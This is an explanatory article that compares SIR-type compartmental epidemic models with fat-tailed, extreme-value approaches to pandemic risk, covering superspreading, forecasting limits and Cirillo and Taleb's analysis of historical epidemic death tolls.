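# Compartmental epidemic models and tail-risk methods for choosing pandemic responses

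## What do the two approaches recommend, and where do they disagree?

Governments have two broad ways of judging how hard to act against a new epidemic. The first uses a compartmental model, a set of equations that sorts a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered and tracks how people move between them. Epidemiologists use these models to project how many people an outbreak will infect and how far a given measure would lower that number. The second uses the statistics of rare, very large events. Its users study the death tolls of past epidemics and plan for the worst outcomes instead of the expected one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) argued in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the danger of extreme death tolls overrides decisions derived from compartmental models.

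Both approaches address how to respond when a new pathogen is spreading. The harm it will do depends largely on two numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. The infection fatality rate, or IFR, is the share of infected people who die. In the first weeks nobody knows either number well. Doctors record mostly people who are visibly ill, so the case fatality rate, which divides deaths by recorded cases, can overstate the danger. Early analyses of Covid-19 in China suggested that 40 to 50 per cent of infections had gone unrecorded.

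Yet strong measures work best in those same weeks, because infections multiply. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that England would have had approximately 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the British lockdown had begun about a week earlier, on or immediately after 16 March. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The figure does come from a model, but any alternative estimate would too, because nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown.

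### The SIR model

The simplest compartmental model is the SIR model, named after its three groups. It goes back to work that the chemist William Kermack and the military doctor Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, in which they tried to explain why an epidemic ends before everyone has caught the disease. Let s, i and r be the fractions of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered, so that s + i + r = 1. Siegenfeld, Kollepara and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, write the model as three equations for how those fractions change over time:

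ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The term βsi is the flow of new infections. It contains both s and i because a susceptible person must meet an infectious one for an infection to occur, and β measures how readily such meetings pass the disease on. The term γi is the flow of people who stop being infectious, whether they recover or die. If γ is 0.1 per day, the average infectious period is ten days. If β is 0.24 per day, an infectious person would infect 2.4 others over that period, which is why R0 = β/γ.

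At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to di/dt = γ(R0 − 1)i. When R0 exceeds 1, infections grow exponentially. With the values just given, they grow at a rate of 0.14 per day and double about every five days, so a week's delay multiplies the number of infected people by roughly 2.7.

Growth slows as susceptible people become scarce. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R0, because from then on each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The herd-immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for this to happen. It equals 1 − 1/R0, or about 58 per cent for an R0 of 2.4. Immunity from vaccination counts equally towards the threshold. Sinha (2022), in *Modeling-informed policy, policy evaluated by modeling*, divides the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness to get the coverage a country needs. At this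 R0, a vaccine that protects 80 per cent of recipients would have to reach about 73 per cent of the population.

The epidemic does not stop at the threshold. In this example about 22 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and those people go on infecting others while the outbreak declines. To find the total, divide the first equation by the third, which gives ds/dr = −R0s and hence s = exp(−R0r). At the end nobody is infected. If z is the share of the population that has caught the disease by then, the share that escaped is 1 − z, and

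z = 1 − exp(−R0z)

This is the final-size equation, which can be solved by repeated substitution but not by a simple formula. For an R0 of 2.4, a first guess of 0.80 on the right-hand side gives 0.85, the next round gives 0.87, and the values settle at 0.88. An unchecked epidemic would therefore infect about 88 per cent of the population, 30 percentage points more than the threshold. The infectious period does not appear in the equation, so a slow disease and a fast one with the same R0 infect the same share of people in the end.

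Multiplying the final size by the IFR gives deaths. The table applies an IFR of 0.9 per cent to several values of R0.

| R0 | Herd-immunity threshold | Final size | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 2,800 |
| 1.6 | 38% | 64% | 5,800 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% | 7,200 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% | 7,900 |
| 3.0 | 67% | 94% | 8,500 |

Raising R0 from 2.0 to 3.0 increases projected deaths by less than a fifth, so for a highly contagious disease an error in R0 hardly changes the projected total. An error in the IFR changes the total proportionally, so doubling the IFR doubles deaths. However, measures that halve the reproduction number from 2.4 to 1.2 and stay in place cut deaths by almost two thirds.

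### From a model to advice

Modellers turn these equations into advice by choosing parameters, simulating the epidemic with and without measures, and comparing the results. Sinha divides the growth of an epidemic into four factors that policy can act on. Masks lower the chance that a contact transmits the disease, distancing lowers the number of contacts, testing and isolation shorten the time in which a person can infect others, and vaccines reduce the number of susceptible people.

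The best-known example comes from the Imperial College team that advised the British government in 2020. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), dated 2 March, is a grid showing how much each combination of measures would reduce cases, deaths and critical-care demand. Two weeks later, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) gave a fuller version in *Report 9*. Their model was more detailed than SIR, simulating individuals who lived in households and met others at school, at work and in the community, but people still passed from susceptible to infected to immune. They assumed an R0 of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and an IFR of 0.9 per cent (95 per cent credible interval 0.4 to 1.4 per cent). With no measures and no change in behaviour, which they called unlikely, they projected that 81 per cent of people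 would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain.

Ferguson and colleagues then added measures, each with an assumed effect. They assumed, for instance, that 70 per cent of households would comply with home isolation, which would cut a patient's contacts outside the household by 75 per cent for a week. The best package for slowing the epidemic without stopping it combined home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70. It halved deaths to about 250,000, but demand for critical-care beds still peaked at eight times the available surge capacity. Suppression, meaning measures strong enough to push the reproduction number below 1, did far better. Under the strictest combination, with distancing and school closures switched on whenever weekly critical-care cases passed 60, the model projected 8,700 deaths over two years. Switching them on at 400 cases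 raised this to 39,000. Suppression did better at every R0 value they tested, from 2.0 to 2.6.

They left the economic and ethical costs of the measures out of the calculation. When modellers include costs, their assumptions about those costs can determine which policy comes out best. Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics*, used versions of SIR in which infections occur at random and searched for the policy with the lowest average total cost. When the cost of measures rose with the number of infected people, as it does for isolation and treatment, a constant level of control beat any policy that tightened as infections rose. When the measures applied to the whole population, as stay-at-home orders do, tightening as infections rose could be better. They concluded that governments should focus on estimating costs and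 epidemic parameters accurately. This is sound advice for a known disease, but it is hard to follow in the first weeks of an outbreak of an unknown one.

### What a tail is

Minimising average cost assumes that the average is a sensible basis for planning, which is true for some quantities, such as height. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of two people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres. Most likely, both are about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people together own a very large fortune, most likely one of them owns nearly all of it.

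Epidemic deaths, like wealth, are concentrated in a few extreme cases. Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at their central estimate of 137.5 million, accounts for about 39 per cent of all the deaths on the list, whereas the tallest of 72 people accounts for less than 2 per cent of their combined height.

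The tail of a probability distribution covers the rare, very large outcomes. A distribution is fat-tailed if its tail follows a power law, meaning that the probability of a toll of at least x is proportional to x^−α for large x, where α is the tail exponent. When α is 1, a toll ten times as large is only ten times as rare. The frequency of very tall people, by contrast, drops much faster with height. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the average of past events does not predict future tolls. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the exponent for epidemics to be below 1, but Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that distributions without a fat tail could fit them equally well.

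Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events near or beyond the largest on record. Its users keep the observations above a high threshold, fit a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it, and extend the curve past the largest observation. Cirillo and Taleb hold up the Netherlands as an example to follow, because engineers there design dams and dykes for the highest sea levels and pay little attention to the average. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, add that the Dutch allow for levels above any in the historical record, which they estimate from the fitted curve.

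### The dispute

Cirillo and Taleb accept SIR models as useful for discussing the bulk of the distribution, meaning the usual range of infections and deaths, and for understanding an epidemic after it has happened. But they write that such models "should never be used for precautionary risk management", which they think should be based on maxima and tail exposure. They call it unrigorous to base policy on a model's average outcome or a few point estimates, and argue that parameter errors compound until scenario analysis fails too. This wording comes from their April 2020 preprint. In the abstract of the *Nature Physics* version, they say more mildly that their findings bear on how far policymakers can rely on these models.

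The errors compound because growth is exponential. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about 4,000-fold in 60 days, and one that doubles every four days grows about 33,000-fold. Taleb and colleagues show that if the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, a quite ordinary kind of variation, the resulting totals follow a power law. Growth slows when susceptible people run short, which limits the effect, but it can still ruin a forecast of the early months.

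*Report 9* is only partly open to the criticism that modellers rely on single estimates. Ferguson and colleagues varied their inputs, but they report checking the relative merits of the policies only for IFRs from 0.25 to 1.0 per cent, although their own credible interval extends to 1.4 per cent. A higher IFR would only have strengthened their case for suppression. In an outbreak where the central estimate favoured mild measures, however, the omitted values could include the scenario that matters most. Siegenfeld and colleagues make a related criticism without using extreme value theory, arguing that a sensitivity analysis captures only the uncertainties that the modeller chose to vary. One of them, Yaneer Bar-Yam, also wrote with Taleb and Cirillo.

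On the tail-risk side, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) argue in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens* that when repeated exposure to extreme events would eventually lead to extinction, governments must act to reduce the risk and must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore recommend acting while an outbreak is small and cheap to stop.

Defenders of transmission models reply that a planner who has decided to act still has to choose what to do. Marion, Hadley and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling*, argue that data alone cannot answer many questions in a pandemic, or cannot answer them before a government must decide, and that models let researchers try out interventions on a computer. Sinha regards this as the models' true value, since the alternative is trial and error with people's lives. In the Dutch case, an engineer who knows the extreme sea level knows how high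 to build a dyke, but a health minister who knows the probability of 50 million deaths still doesn't know whether closing schools would prevent any of them. Cirillo and Taleb's list contains death tolls but no record of what anyone did to limit them, so no analysis of it alone can separate useful measures from useless ones.

How far planners can trust the models depends on what is unknown. *Optimising pandemic response through vaccination strategies using neural networks* (2025) follows the economists Frank Knight and Kenneth Arrow in separating risk from uncertainty. Under risk, planners know the parameters and only the epidemic's course is random, as in the calculations of Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues. Under uncertainty, the parameters are unknown or the model may be wrong. Deep uncertainty is the severe case, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the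 probabilities of its inputs. An essay in Prospect magazine describes the distinction as one between puzzles and mysteries. Whether confirmed British cases will pass 100,000 by a given date is a puzzle, because everyone can eventually check the answer. How serious the outbreak will be and what it will do to the economy are mysteries, because the answers may stay unclear even after it is over.

In March 2020 the two camps largely agreed on what to do, since Ferguson and colleagues also called for early and drastic action. They disagree about how to respond to a pathogen that is probably mild but has a small, unquantifiable chance of being very lethal. A planner who averages over scenarios may wait for better estimates of the infection fatality rate before closing anything, while one who focuses on tail risk will want to act at once. The second planner will still need some model of transmission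 to choose the measures.

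## When do compartmental models mislead about extreme outbreaks?

Compartmental models can mislead about extreme outbreaks in several ways, and their importance depends on the stage of the epidemic. An error in the growth rate can make a forecast of the first two months badly wrong but barely change the predicted final total. Chance and superspreading largely determine whether a few cases become an epidemic, but they have little effect on its course once thousands of people have been infected. Epidemiologists have a remedy for most of these problems, usually a more elaborate model, though some remedies only replace one problem with another.

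### Errors in the growth rate

Early in an outbreak, infections multiply by exp(rt) over t days, where r is the daily growth rate. Suppose a modeller estimates r at 0.15, a doubling time of 4.6 days, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.03. After 60 days, rt has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the median growth in infections is a factor of exp(9), or about 8,100.

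The mean is higher than the median because a growth rate above the best estimate adds far more infections than one equally far below it removes. A growth rate of 0.18 multiplies infections by 49,000, and one of 0.12 by only 1,300. The mean multiplier over the whole distribution is exp(9 + 1.8²/2), or about 41,000. A modeller who runs the equations once, with the best estimate of r, gets the median of 8,100 and understates expected infections by a factor of five.

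With normal errors in r, the multiplication has a lognormal distribution, which is very wide but not fat-tailed. Taleb and colleagues get a power law by giving r an exponential distribution instead. If its parameter is λ, the mean of r is 1/λ and the probability that r exceeds x is exp(−λx). The multiplication M = exp(rt) exceeds m exactly when r exceeds ln(m)/t, so

P(M > m) = exp(−λ ln(m)/t) = m^(−λ/t)

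This is a power law with tail exponent λ/t, which shrinks as the forecast horizon t grows. If the mean of r is 0.15, λ is about 6.7. The exponent then falls to 1 after about a week, when the distribution's theoretical mean becomes infinite, and to 0.11 after 60 days.

The power law depends on assuming that r is exponentially distributed, which allows growth rates that no epidemic reaches. With a mean of 0.15, the distribution gives a probability of about 1 per cent that infections double every day or faster. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, note that reported doubling times for Covid-19 exceeded one day in every country. Any upper limit on r also sets an upper limit on M, beyond which the power law no longer applies. Uncertainty about growth still raises the expected number of infections for any distribution of r.

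Modellers can draw r many times from its distribution and run the model for each draw, so that the average includes fast outbreaks. This works only if the distribution is right. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the mean would be 90 times the median, and in the first weeks a modeller may be unable to tell which value is right. On this point, Cirillo and Taleb are right that parameter errors can make scenario analysis unreliable.

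### The limit set by population

An epidemic's exponential growth slows as fewer people remain to infect. In a country of 66 million with 100 initial infections, infections growing at 0.15 per day would exceed the entire population on day 90, so growth must slow long before then. The final size is about 58 per cent of the population at an R0 of 1.5 and 99 per cent at 4.5, so tripling R0 raises infections and deaths by only 70 per cent.

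The effect of the IFR on deaths does not level off in the relevant range. Deaths at the upper end of Ferguson and colleagues' credible interval for the IFR are three and a half times those at the lower end. Late in an uncontrolled epidemic, a planner who fears an extreme death toll should worry more about the IFR than about whether R0 is 3 or 4, although the growth rate still determines how soon hospitals fill up.

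The total share of people infected is very sensitive to the reproduction number when control measures hold that number close to 1. A reproduction number of 1.1 throughout the epidemic gives a final size of 18 per cent, and 1.3 gives 42 per cent, whereas overestimating an R0 of 2.4 by the same 0.2 adds less than 3 percentage points. The limit on total infections also assumes lasting immunity. Siegenfeld and colleagues point out that if immunity wanes, people can catch the disease again and the epidemic has no final size.

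The population limit also changes the effect of fluctuations in transmission, such as those that weather or behaviour might cause. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) shows that when these fluctuations affect the whole population at once, the expected size of an outbreak can grow exponentially even if R0 is below 1. That calculation uses a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new cases and susceptible people never run out. For a finite population, *Outbreak-size distributions under fluctuating rates* (2023) finds that fluctuations skew the distribution towards unusually small outbreaks. The possibility of exponential growth is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that final death tolls are fat-tailed.

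### Superspreading

In the SIR equations, every infected person passes on the disease at the same average rate, but real transmission is much more uneven. In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, McKee, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected contact-tracing records for thousands of people infected with the Covid-19 virus and found that 67 per cent infected nobody and 3 per cent infected more than five others.

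Epidemiologists usually describe this variation with a negative binomial distribution. Each infected person is expected to cause a certain number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean R0, and the actual number varies randomly around it. The dispersion parameter, k, determines how much the expected numbers differ between people. The variance in actual infections is R0 + R0²/k, so a smaller k means more superspreading. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, put k at about 0.1, which implies that roughly 10 per cent of cases caused 80 per cent of transmission. McKee and colleagues estimated 0.27, which implies that 17 per cent of cases caused that share.

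These estimates are sensitive to how researchers handle gaps in contact tracing. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* shows that estimates of k for several diseases rise about tenfold when researchers exclude the last recorded cases in each transmission chain, who may have infected people nobody traced.

The negative binomial has an exponential tail. For large numbers of infections, each additional one multiplies the probability by roughly R0/(R0 + k), which is 0.94 if R0 is 2.6 and k is 0.16. A person infecting more than 200 people is then less than 1/500 as likely as a person infecting more than 100. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, it would be about a third as likely.

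For *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, Wong and Collins (2020) searched the literature for events in which one person infected more than six others. They found 60, 45 involving the Covid-19 virus and 15 the related SARS virus. The largest had 187 secondary cases. They estimated a tail exponent between 1 and 2, which means a finite mean but an infinite variance, and rejected the negative binomial distribution. The result held when they multiplied each count by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and when they deleted up to ten events.

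Published events are a biased sample, however, because researchers are more likely to write up a gathering if many people fell ill. Wong and Collins therefore added 14 events from news reports and separately analysed 5,165 traced cases in South Korea. They considered the results similar, but the estimates correspond to exponents from about 1.2 to 3.3, and the variance is finite for exponents above 2.

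Later work has not settled the shape of the tail. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* (Kremer, Torneri and colleagues, 2021) compared four distributions, none of them a power law, on contact-tracing data from Hong Kong, India and Rwanda. A Poisson-lognormal distribution, whose tail is heavier than the negative binomial's but lighter than a power law's, fitted best in Hong Kong and India. But its visible advantage was a closer match to the share of people who infected exactly one other, which is evidence about the bulk of the distribution rather than the tail.

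Among the 9,591 people in the records that McKee and colleagues collected, a lecturer infected 81 others and a fitness instructor infected 101. By a rough calculation, their fitted negative binomial gives an expected number of about one ten-millionth for people infecting 81 or more in a group that size, so its tail is far too thin. This is weaker evidence for a power law than it appears, because the fitted mean is only 0.88, well below R0. *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (Rousse, Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) attributes similarly low means to missed infections and to restrictions in force during tracing. A negative binomial with a mean of 2.6 and a k of 0.16 would produce about three people infecting 81 or more in a group of the same size.

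Bernal-Alvarado, Delepine and Ramírez-Guzmán (2026), in *From Stochastic Shocks to Macroscopic Tails*, report a similar failure for MERS, another coronavirus disease. One patient infected 80 people, but their fitted negative binomial distribution gave this event a probability of practically zero. The Moyal distribution, which physicists use to model the energy that particles lose in matter, fitted it better. Its right tail falls off exponentially, so a distribution does not need a power-law tail to accommodate such events.

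Two distributions of how many people each case infects can be similar for ordinary cases and very different for extreme ones. The table shows how many of every million infected people would pass the virus to a given number of others under two of the distributions that Rousse and colleagues compared. Both have an R0 of 1.3, and in both about 10 per cent of cases cause 80 per cent of infections.

| Number of others infected | Negative binomial, k = 0.11 | Power law, α = 1.2 |
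|---|---|---|
| None | 750,000 | 810,000 |
| More than 10 | 34,000 | 14,000 |
| More than 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| More than 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 66 |

But the difference matters less for the epidemic as a whole than it appears to in the table. Rousse and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a city of one million, starting from 100 imported cases and using a low R0 so that chance would have a large effect. Fatter tails made outbreaks die out more often, but once a major outbreak was under way, its curve followed the deterministic one whichever distribution they used. They also proved that the simulated and deterministic curves converge in very large populations, but only for distributions with a finite variance. The proof does not cover the exponents that Wong and Collins estimated, so for those the evidence comes only from the simulations.

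Variation in infectiousness makes small outbreaks much more common. Althouse, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*, simulated outbreaks that began with one case at an R0 of 2.6. When infectiousness varied widely (k = 0.16), 77 per cent of outbreaks ended with fewer than ten infections, compared with 11 per cent when everyone was equally infectious. A stochastic SIR model, in which infections and recoveries occur at random, gives an intermediate result. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, give the standard result that an outbreak starting from one case dies out with probability 1/R0, here 38 per cent.

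A single imported case has a fair chance of causing no outbreak, but that chance shrinks as introductions accumulate. If each introduction has a 0.77 probability of dying out, the probability that ten independent introductions all die out is only 7 per cent. Outbreaks that do survive start with a few large transmission events and initially grow faster than their R0 implies, so growth rates estimated from early data can be too high.

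Averages over simulations can mislead for the same reason. In one simulation by Bernal-Alvarado and colleagues, with 10,000 people and very unequal infectiousness, the average over all runs peaked at 5,237 infected people, while the average over runs in which the outbreak took hold peaked at 7,934. The lower figure includes outbreaks that died out early, so it is a poor guide to hospital capacity, which planners need when an outbreak does take hold. The deterministic curve was too high, with a peak of 9,055.

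Superspreading also affects which measures work. Althouse and colleagues calculated that, starting from a reproduction number of 3, limiting everyone to ten infections would lower it to 1.09. Limiting only half of the people who would otherwise infect more than ten would lower it to 2.06. They did not specify how to do this. Wong and Collins simulated isolating everyone with more than ten contacts in two networks of 1,000 people with the same average number of contacts. This stopped the epidemic in the network where contacts were concentrated in a few people, and required isolating a fifth of the population. It did not stop the epidemic in the network where contacts were evenly distributed, even though half of the population was isolated.

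Authorities can seldom identify superspreaders in advance. McKee and colleagues found that superspreaders had more than twice as many contacts as other cases, but only 6 per cent of records listed contacts. Limiting crowded indoor gatherings is more practical, and Taleb and colleagues put reducing superspreading events first on their list of measures. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* notes that the virus is harder to eradicate if transmission is more even across cases. Banning large events would not be enough in that situation.

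### Assumed structure

Varying R0 over a wide range may still produce a narrow set of epidemics, because every run has the same built-in structure. Siegenfeld and colleagues examined which simplifications cause this and found that some are harmless. Leaving out people who are infected but not yet infectious changes the timing of the curve, but an SIR model with adjusted rates still gives the same early growth, R0 and final size. Differences in infectiousness alone also have no effect in a large, well-mixed population, which agrees with simulations by Rousse and colleagues.

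Differences in susceptibility do change the total number of people infected. Suppose R0 is 2 and half the population is nine times as susceptible as the other half. The more susceptible people catch the disease early, and the epidemic then slows because those who remain are harder to infect. The final-size equation, applied to each half, shows that about 51 per cent of the population is infected in total, compared with 80 per cent in a uniform population.

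The same holds when the people who spread the disease most are also the most likely to catch it, for example because they have more contacts. *Beyond R0* (2020) derives an equation for contact networks that uses the whole distribution of secondary infections, and shows that R0 alone does not determine the final size. Siegenfeld and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given R0, this kind of variation never increases the final size. In these cases, the uniform model errs on the pessimistic side, so planners can use it as an upper limit when preparing for the worst.

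The error is more serious for timing and policy. A uniform SIR model with constant parameters has one peak, but real epidemics can have several, or a plateau. In the Indian state of Chhattisgarh in 2021, three of 27 districts peaked around 16 April and the rest around 6 May, so statewide cases stayed level for weeks. Siegenfeld and colleagues simulated an epidemic in five loosely connected groups. Just before cases rose again, a forecaster using a uniform model would have concluded that the epidemic was ending.

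A model in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else cannot represent travel restrictions, so an analyst using one cannot find that they work. The standard equations also cannot represent elimination, because they treat the number of infected people as a continuous quantity that shrinks but never reaches zero, so infections always return when measures end. Siegenfeld and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 with whole numbers of people and random infections, and in some runs the disease disappeared during the restrictions and no second wave followed. For a lethal pathogen, the inability to represent elimination may be the most harmful of the structural errors, since it makes the best outcome look impossible.

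Age-structured, network and individual-based models, such as the one behind *Report 9*, address much of this. Siegenfeld and colleagues accept that such models can overcome some of the limits, but warn that modelers may still add detail in one place and leave out something more important elsewhere.

### Predicting the peak

Governments in a first wave want to know when infections will peak and how high. To test whether early data can predict this, Castro and colleagues added a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. If enough of them stay confined, infections start to fall. Otherwise growth slows for a time and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not prove that a lockdown is succeeding.

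They fitted the model to official Spanish counts from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched those counts well but gave only a 26 per cent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Its 95 per cent interval ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and infections peaked around 18 April. The tightening may have caused the peak, so the outcome does not show that the 26 per cent estimate was wrong.

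Better counts would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues used their own equations to generate noise-free data for an epidemic that the lockdown would fail to control. When they fitted the model to the growth phase, the possible trajectories still varied widely, with a 3 per cent chance of control. More data did not always narrow the range, and even with three weeks of data after the Spanish peak, the estimated date on which cases would fall below 1,000 was spread over about three months. They conclude that forecasters can confidently give only the probabilities of different outcomes, as modellers who publish ranges already do.

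Chance adds to the uncertainty even when a model's parameters are known. Rojas-Venegas and colleagues kept all parameters fixed and calculated the probability of every possible course of an SIR epidemic. The uncertainty was greatest around the peak and shrank only for forecasts made close to it. They modeled only 100 people because of the computing memory required. In a country with thousands of cases, random variation between individuals mostly averages out, but it remains important for small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that for outbreaks certain to die out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless the reproduction number is below about 0.41, even with perfectly known parameters.

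People's responses can also keep a large epidemic unpredictable. *Epidemic Forecast Follies* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2023) models a reproduction number that changes as governments tighten restrictions when the epidemic worsens and relax them when it wanes. In the model, epidemics with identical starting points varied widely in duration and total infections.

Forecasters do better with familiar diseases. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) combines SIR equations with past seasonal trends for hospitals in Santiago, Chile. The model predicted the date of the peak at least two weeks ahead in every hospital, but its forecasts of the peak's height became reliable only later, after growth had accelerated and begun to slow. A new pathogen has no data from earlier seasons, so planners have to decide on hospital capacity and restrictions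 before anyone can forecast the peak.

### How often extreme pathogens emerge

Every calculation so far starts with at least one infected person. The equations don't include how often a new pathogen reaches humans, or how likely it is to be as lethal as SARS and as contagious as influenza. Planners need both to decide how much to spend on preparedness.

In *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025) studied a stochastic model that advances one generation of infections at a time. Above a critical reproduction number, its outbreaks are mostly either very small or very large, so the expected number of small ones before the first large one can be calculated from the probability of each kind. If 77 per cent stay small, as in the simulations by Althouse and colleagues, the first large epidemic comes on average with the fourth or fifth introduction. Modellers need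 a separate estimate of how often introductions occur to know whether five will take two years or two centuries.

Past frequencies may be a poor guide to that input. Taleb and colleagues argue that the intervals between historical pandemics understate the present risk, because global transport now connects populations that used to be separate. They rely on an earlier predator-prey model in which more long-range movement eventually made extinction certain. This stylised ecological model gives a reason to expect the risk to rise, but it cannot show by how much. The main direct evidence for the size of the risk is the death tolls of past epidemics, to which Cirillo and Taleb fitted their power law.

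## Are epidemic death tolls fat-tailed?

Epidemic death tolls are extremely unequal. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that they follow a power law and Corral doubts it, but the historical record is too short and patchy to settle the question. Other researchers have since found a power law in a larger data set, though for a different quantity. For planning, the choice of distribution matters less than how often new epidemics start and whether past tolls are still a fair guide to future ones.

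### The case for a power law

Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics ends with Covid-19, which they entered at 133,500 deaths because they were writing in April 2020. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for nearly three quarters of all the deaths on the list.

Their main graphical evidence is a maximum-to-sum plot. Going through the list in date order, they divide the largest toll so far by the sum of all tolls so far. This ratio approaches zero as epidemics accumulate if the underlying mean is finite. If the mean is infinite, it does not, because new records keep occurring that are comparable to the sum of all earlier tolls. The ratio is 0.65 after the Black Death, the eleventh epidemic on the list, and still 0.39 after all 72.

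To estimate the tail itself, they used a standard tool of extreme value theory, the generalized Pareto distribution. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow this curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The probability that a toll exceeds x, given that it exceeds the threshold u, is

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

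Here β sets the scale and ξ is the inverse of the tail exponent α. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

A threshold of about 200,000 deaths gave the best fit and left 25 epidemics. The estimates were 1.62 for ξ and 1.17 million for β, so α is about 0.62 and a toll ten times as large is only about four times as rare. According to the fitted curve, 19 per cent of epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths also pass 10 million, and 5 per cent pass 100 million. The list matches this closely, with five of the 25 epidemics (20 per cent) passing 10 million and one (4 per cent) passing 100 million.

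An infinite mean cannot be literally true, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed each toll x into a new number z before fitting the curve:

z = L − H ln((H − x)/(H − L))

H is the world population, 7.7 billion, and L is the smallest toll they count. The transformation hardly changes any toll on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, becomes 138.7 million. But z goes to infinity as x approaches H, so they could fit the power law to z and then convert the result back to deaths. The resulting distribution follows a power law across the observed range but allows no toll above 7.7 billion, so its mean is finite.

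They call this the shadow mean, because it allows for events too rare to have appeared in the data. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. These epidemics make up 34.7 per cent of the list, and the smaller ones add little, so the overall mean is about 7 million instead of the simple average of 4.9 million.

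Their published parameters imply a higher figure, however. With ξ at 1.62, β at 1.17 million and a limit of 7.7 billion, the mean toll above the threshold is about 57 million. Multiplying that by 0.347, the share of epidemics above the threshold, gives roughly 20 million, so the 20.1 million appears to be the average over all 72 epidemics. Their formula uses a version of β that already accounts for this share, so multiplying by it again to get 7 million counts it twice.

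### How firm the estimate is

The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors above 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. A 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in a footnote but prefer to treat the mean as infinite, based on their plots. The evidence for infinite variance is stronger, because that requires only that ξ be at least 0.5, which is 2.2 standard errors below the estimate. Infinite variance is enough to make the average of past tolls unreliable.

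They also tested whether errors in the historical record could have produced the result. In one test they made 10,000 copies of the data and changed every toll at random by up to 20 per cent either way. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.10. But the historical uncertainty is much wider than that. Their table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza and 75 to 200 million for the Black Death.

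In the other test, they made 10,000 copies of the list, deleted between one and seven epidemics at random from each, and again found ξ above 1. Deleting seven removes, on average, only two or three of the 25 epidemics that determine the estimate. The main source of uncertainty is that history could have produced a different 25 epidemics. The standard error of 0.52 measures this if the epidemics on the list are a fair sample, but neither test does.

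### Missing epidemics

Corral argues that the epidemics in the list are not a fair sample. Between 735 and 1485 the list contains only one epidemic, the Black Death. From 2008 onwards it contains 11, nine of which killed at most about 11,000 people each. Epidemics of that size surely happened in the Middle Ages too, but either nobody recorded them or the compilers of the list, much of which comes from Wikipedia, did not find the records. In one history of epidemics in Spain, Corral found ten that had each killed more than 10,000 people and were missing from the list.

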